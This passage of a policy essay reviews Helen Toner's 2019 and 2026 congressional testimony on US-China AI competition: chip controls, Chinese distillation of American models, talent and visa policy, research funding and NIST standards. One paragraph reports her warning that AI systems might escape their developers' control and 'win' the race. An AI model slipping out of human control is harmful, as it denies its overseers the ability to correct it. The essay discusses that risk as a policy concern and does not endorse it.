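Toner's reasoning about the first premise has changed, even though her advice on research stayed much the same. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train any advanced model, including one for medicine or translation, so they mostly affect civilian work. In 2019 Toner treated that kind of effect as a strong reason against a restriction. She later gave more weight to the importance of the technology as a whole. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, her written statement for the 2025 hearing, calls AI increasingly "strategically critical" and says that human-level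 systems would transform the international order. For someone who believes that, the small share of military uses is no longer a good guide to what is at stake.

### Distillation and the exchange with Hawley

The 2026 hearing tested Toner's preference for narrow measures more severely, because senators wanted to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all Chinese companies, used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to collect answers from its models for distillation, which broke its terms of service.

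Google researchers published the original version of distillation in 2015, and American companies routinely use the method to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Chinese developers thus learned the technique from open research, but they got the valuable part, the answers, as customers of a commercial service.

When Jensen called DeepSeek's work "straight-up stealing" in 2025, Toner interrupted to disagree. She said the company had used distillation, a common method, as one small part of an innovative project. By 2026 she accepted that there was strong evidence of large-scale copying by Chinese companies. She still thought it unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so closely, and pointed out that distillation cannot reproduce a whole model.

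Her advice resembled her 2019 testimony. She thought heavy-handed measures against distillation would also block legitimate customers and might draw resources away from worse threats, such as cyberattacks. She preferred to help companies share warnings. They already shared some, but their lawyers feared that closer cooperation would break competition law. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) reported that she considered clearer antitrust guidance the best immediate remedy. She asked for "a scalpel" against insider threats, meaning careful checks on people with access to important secrets, and warned against a "sledgehammer" of measures against immigrants.

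Toner made the newer points in her testimony in response to questions. Durbin asked whether the government should be more involved in developing AI, and Toner said that the mismatch between the technology's importance and the government's small role was unprecedented. Senator Josh Hawley followed up by asking what good it would do to beat China if American companies put millions of Americans out of work and took everyone's data. His question was a harsher version of the one Kamphausen asked in 2019, and this time Toner largely agreed with the premise. She said the government should believe the companies when they said they were trying to replace human workers, and that they might succeed within ten years.

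In the best-known part of her answer, which CSET published, she said that, as things stood, the AI itself would win any race between the United States and China. She still wanted American companies to stay ahead, but she argued that a lead would be worthless if nobody could control the systems they built. She had told senators earlier that the companies did not know whether they could control them.

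Ding warned in his 2019 statement about losing control of AI, while Toner's recommendations that year addressed safety only through technical standards. Her remedy in 2026 was more disclosure, but of a different kind from the open publishing she had defended in 2019. She wanted companies to guard their methods and weights closely, but to reveal test results, their models' goals, why they thought their safeguards were sufficient, and how far AI was automating their own research. The most sensitive information could go only to the government or independent auditors.

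## Foreign talent, research funding and standards

Toner asked Congress to improve immigration options because she saw the supply of skilled people as one of the main limits on progress in AI. The United States drew them from all over the world, an advantage she described as "ours to lose". A Chinese researcher at an American company contributes to American work and, as she pointed out to Commissioner Lewis, is not working in China.

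A chart in her written statement showed the United States gaining far more patent holders through migration than any other country. China was trying to change that with its Thousand Talents Plan, which recruited scientists from abroad.

The obvious difficulty is that some Chinese students go home after learning a great deal in the United States. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, accepted in a March 2026 brief that China benefits from American universities, but argued that what matters is whether the United States benefits more, and under what conditions.

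That depends partly on what happens to the work of those who leave. The United States accounts for about 70 percent of patent citations to the research of American-trained scientists before they emigrate and about 50 percent afterwards, which is still five times the share of the country they move to. These averages cover all of science and engineering and every destination, so they may not hold for an AI researcher who returns to China to start a company.

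### What the talent figures measured

Toner's written figures described narrow groups. She widened both of them when she spoke:

| Claim | Written statement | Spoken statement |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born share | 59 percent of computer scientists with PhDs and 51 percent of those with master's degrees | Around half of the American AI workforce |
| Wish to stay | Over 85 percent of Chinese and Indian PhD students in computer science and engineering | 85 to 90 percent of Chinese students of computer science |

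The written figures do not give the foreign-born share of the AI workforce, since many computer scientists do not work on AI and many AI engineers have neither a master's degree nor a PhD. The second change matters more for policy because Chinese undergraduates and master's students may have quite different plans from people who have spent five or six years on an American doctorate.

Toner also told the commissioners that most of the Chinese students who wanted to stay in the United States did so. This claim concerns the stay rate, which is the share of foreign graduates still living in the country a set number of years after their degree. The figure in her written testimony measured only students' intentions.

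Later CSET research supported her on PhD graduates. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022) covered foreign students who earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) between 2000 and 2015. About 77 percent were still in the United States in early 2017, and the share was higher among Chinese graduates (about 90 percent) and Indian graduates (87 percent). All of them had graduated before relations between the United States and China deteriorated.

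### Lewis and Borgeas on Chinese students

Toner could give Lewis only one figure on Chinese students and researchers in American AI, which was around 20 percent for workers in Silicon Valley. Lewis said he learned nothing from that figure. He was right, because without a total the commissioners could not judge the size of the benefit or the risk. He then asked Ding, but Cleveland was short of time and moved the question to the written record. Kania said that CSET was working on a better count.

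Commissioner Andreas Borgeas asked whether universities should restrict admission or funding for people with known or suspected state sponsorship. He also suggested a naturalisation scheme, lasting perhaps five years, to keep foreign talent in the country.

Toner accepted that the government should turn away some applicants with strong ties to "institutions of concern". She thought these applicants were a very small minority and that long delays for everyone else were hurting the United States, so officials needed to screen for the risk more narrowly. She was open to the naturalisation scheme, but also wanted a clearer path from student to permanent resident, faster processing and a review of the limits on H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers.

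Toner said the H-1B limits hit China especially hard, but she seems to have confused two rules. The annual H-1B cap applies to all nationalities together. The limits that most affect Chinese and Indian applicants are on green cards, which give permanent residence, because citizens of any one country can normally receive at most 7 percent of them in a year.

Kania wanted the government to start by identifying the organisations that recruit students and scientists on behalf of the Chinese state, including innovation centres in Silicon Valley and Boston. This would complement Toner's narrower screening because officials would not have to guess each applicant's loyalties.

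Commissioner Lee asked how to make sure that the good jobs AI created would be in the United States. Toner answered that American workers needed to be able to move to more productive places, and that housing policy could make this easier or harder.

### Where leading Chinese researchers work now

The best evidence on Toner's claim comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* They sampled 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 were working or studying at American institutions that year and had taken their first degree in China, a rough sign of origin. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

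Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The rest were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. They had stayed through visa delays, espionage cases that often failed, and pandemic travel bans. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 set up Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The loss can therefore be serious even when the stay rate is high, if one of the few who leave builds a leading competitor.

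The study followed people who had already succeeded in the United States, so it could not measure how many talented Chinese students never came. Sheehan and Zhuang were less optimistic on that question. In the 2019 sample, 59 percent of the researchers worked at American institutions and 11 percent at Chinese ones. In a similar sample from 2022, the American share fell to 42 percent and the Chinese share rose to 28 percent. Nearly half of the researchers in the 2022 sample came from China, up from 29 percent in 2019. More Chinese researchers seemed to be staying at home, where they could now do leading research in their own language.

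Several newer figures suggest that retention is weakening too, although none of them is specific to AI:

- Among physicists who earned American PhDs in 2025, non-US citizens left the country at nearly double the previous year's rate, as Zhang (2026), in *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*, reported. It was the largest one-year increase since 1997.
- AIP, the American Institute of Physics, cites a 2026 study by Azoulay and colleagues in which the proportion of non-US scientists who expected to stay fell by 30.8 percent. Among US citizens the fall was 15.8 percent.
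- ICAS's *Coming Home*, from the Institute for China-America Studies, describes a survey in which students in STEM programmes were about evenly split between staying and returning to China.

ICAS contrasts that even split with an 87 percent stay rate a decade earlier, but this compares plans with what people did. The physics figures are more reliable because they record where graduates went. AIP is certain that changes in science funding and visa policy contributed, though its survey did not ask graduates why they left.

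Toner's 2019 claim has therefore held for established researchers who were already in the United States. The supply of younger researchers to replace them looks less secure. Toner called the country the "obvious choice" for researchers everywhere, but that is no longer clearly true for a Chinese student choosing a graduate school in 2026.

### Visa policy since the testimony

CSET published the immigration study that Toner had promised the commissioners, *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, in September 2019. Congress came closest to acting on such proposals in February 2022, when the House voted to exempt foreigners with STEM doctorates from the annual limits on green cards. Negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August.

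Presidents made most of the changes that did happen. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported military-civil fusion. President Biden kept the rule. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started STEM graduate programmes each year.

The rule was based on an applicant's institution, as Toner had suggested to Borgeas. But she had also asked for restrictions that were narrow and clearly explained. The rule potentially covered between a sixth and a quarter of the students, far more than the very small minority she had in mind. The government also did not publish a list of the organisations, so applicants could not tell in advance whether the rule applied to them.

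Biden's officials moved closer to her advice in January 2022, when they clarified how scientists and engineers could qualify for some visas and green cards without an H-1B. They could not raise the limits Congress had set, so the queues for Chinese and Indian applicants remained.

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August, Trump was saying the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Even if few students lost their visas, the reversal made it harder to plan a five-year degree in the United States.

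In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. Employers generally did not have to pay it for foreign graduates of American universities who switched from a student visa, so the fee mostly affected recruitment from abroad. Since February 2026, another rule has given jobs with higher wages for their occupation and area better odds in the H-1B lottery. This could help experienced AI engineers, but it lowers the odds for new graduates in junior posts.

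Toner warned in 2019 that other countries, including China, were using immigration policy to compete for talent. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that does not require an employer's invitation. The visa is too new to have had much effect on where researchers live.

### Money for basic research

Toner called fundamental research the backbone of the American advantage in AI, and said no major federal effort had strengthened it during the deep-learning boom. That claim was somewhat unfair to the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had announced more than $2 billion for AI in September 2018. But DARPA's money served military needs, and Toner wanted support for the field as a whole.

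Lee asked how much the United States should invest, and when. Toner did not name a sum, but said that research funding and immigration were by far the most obvious investments and that both were politically difficult. She called the failure to admit more outstanding researchers a "self-inflicted wound".

Commissioner Michael McDevitt asked what could be learned from the American response to Sputnik. Toner left the answer to Ding, who said that the shock led to the creation of DARPA's forerunner but that Americans may have overestimated Soviet technology. He also thought the post-Sputnik model no longer fit. The government had then paid for military inventions that later found civilian uses, whereas in AI the armed forces would have to adopt what companies had already made.

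Ding was also more concerned than Toner with the gap between a research result and a product. His example was Neurala, an American start-up that made drone software. It failed to attract investment from the US military and turned to a firm backed by a Chinese state-run company. More money for university research would not have helped Neurala, so Ding proposed Pentagon loans for risky young companies.

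Congress responded to the general demand for research money in January 2021 by enacting the National AI Initiative Act, which authorised about $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still provide the money each year. Stanford University's AI Index nevertheless found that civilian federal spending on AI research more than tripled between 2018 and 2023, to about $1.8 billion a year.

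The largest American technology companies now spend more than that on data centres in a week. This weakens the idea that federal grants drive progress at the frontier, but grants still pay for work that companies have little reason to do or publish. They also support many of the doctoral students whom the companies later hire, so cutting research funding reduces the supply of talent.

That connection became important in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half while largely protecting AI. The cut would probably have hurt AI research anyway, because the field depends on mathematics, statistics and other subjects that the proposal did not protect. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the foundation about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.

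### Standards and the reliability problem

Technical standards are agreed specifications for how products work or how to test them. A company whose methods become the standard can sell its products without redesigning them, and may collect royalties on its patents. China had begun to organise its work on AI standards by January 2018, when a government standards institute published a white paper on them. That April, Beijing hosted the first meeting of a new international committee on AI standards.

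Toner wanted Congress to fund similar work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When Lewis asked what kind of standards she meant, she admitted that it was "a little unclear", because people used the term for different things. One discussion was about ethical principles, such as those the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had just issued and a similar recent set from Beijing. The principles were typically that AI should be fair, understandable and good for humanity. Toner considered them positive but too general to be of much practical use.

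Toner was more interested in reliability. Machine-learning systems often failed in unexpected conditions and were vulnerable to hacking, and she said they were not ready for safety-critical uses, in which a failure can injure or kill. Earlier in the session, Commissioner Wessel had given the example of a self-driving car that could recognise a person or a cyclist but could not interpret a branch falling in front of it.

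Engineers can check some conventional software by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program always does what its specification requires. Toner said the method was poorly suited to machine learning. Nobody can write down exactly what every pedestrian looks like, for example, so a system that detects pedestrians has no complete specification to check it against. Its behaviour also comes from a very large set of learned numbers rather than rules an engineer can read. She concluded that researchers still had to work out how to measure whether a system was ready, a more basic task than setting a minimum standard.

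This was the most far-sighted part of her case for NIST, although others later came to share it. Congress had separately created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on how to establish "justified confidence" in AI systems.

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It covers qualities including reliability, safety, security and fairness. It says that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, so the problem Toner described was still unsolved nearly four years later.

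Developers of self-driving cars have made progress without a general solution. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since compared its crash rates with those of human drivers over many millions of miles. These comparisons are good evidence about one service in the places where it operates, but they do not provide a test for a medical system or a general-purpose language model. Much of the evidence also came only after the cars were on the road.

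NIST's work later moved towards the most advanced models. In November 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute there, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in June 2025. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models come directly from the measurement work Toner wanted NIST to do.

The 2021 act authorised about $390 million over five years for AI at NIST, but in 2024 Congress cut the agency's total budget from $1.63 billion to about $1.46 billion. It set aside up to $10 million of the reduced budget for the new institute, a small amount compared with the cost of building the systems to be tested.

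### The Commission's 2019 report

The Commission's November 2019 annual report proposed widening a tax credit for companies to cover some of the work of turning research into new products, and the early deployment of those products. This was closer to Ding's concern about commercialisation than to Toner's request for basic research funding. The report did not ask Congress to ease visas for AI researchers or to give NIST more money for AI standards.

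The Commission asked for a study of whether Chinese organisations were shaping international standards in their government's favour. Toner had asked the US government to improve its ability to measure AI. The two proposals are compatible, but the Commission's study would not make AI systems more reliable.

The report took a similarly defensive approach to universities. It called for an official assessment of US-China technical cooperation, including whether the Chinese military benefited from American research. It also recommended reviving an FBI advisory board on which universities and federal agencies could discuss espionage and export controls. This recommendation overlaps somewhat with Toner's advice to give researchers information, but Kania is a more likely source. Her written statement, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission printed with the transcript, cites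 a 2018 letter in which a universities' association asked for the same thing.

Congress and the White House later adopted more of Toner's recommendations than the Commission did, but this is weak evidence that she influenced them. In February 2019, four months before the hearing, President Trump had ordered NIST to prepare a plan for AI standards, and Toner presented her request as support for work already under way. Ding and Kania also urged the government to keep attracting foreign talent, and Kania called for more basic science.

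The national commission on AI and defence also supported these proposals. Its final report of March 2021 recommended raising civilian federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and giving green cards to foreigners who earned STEM doctorates at American universities. Congress has adopted neither proposal, even though the commission had far more staff and political influence than a single witness.
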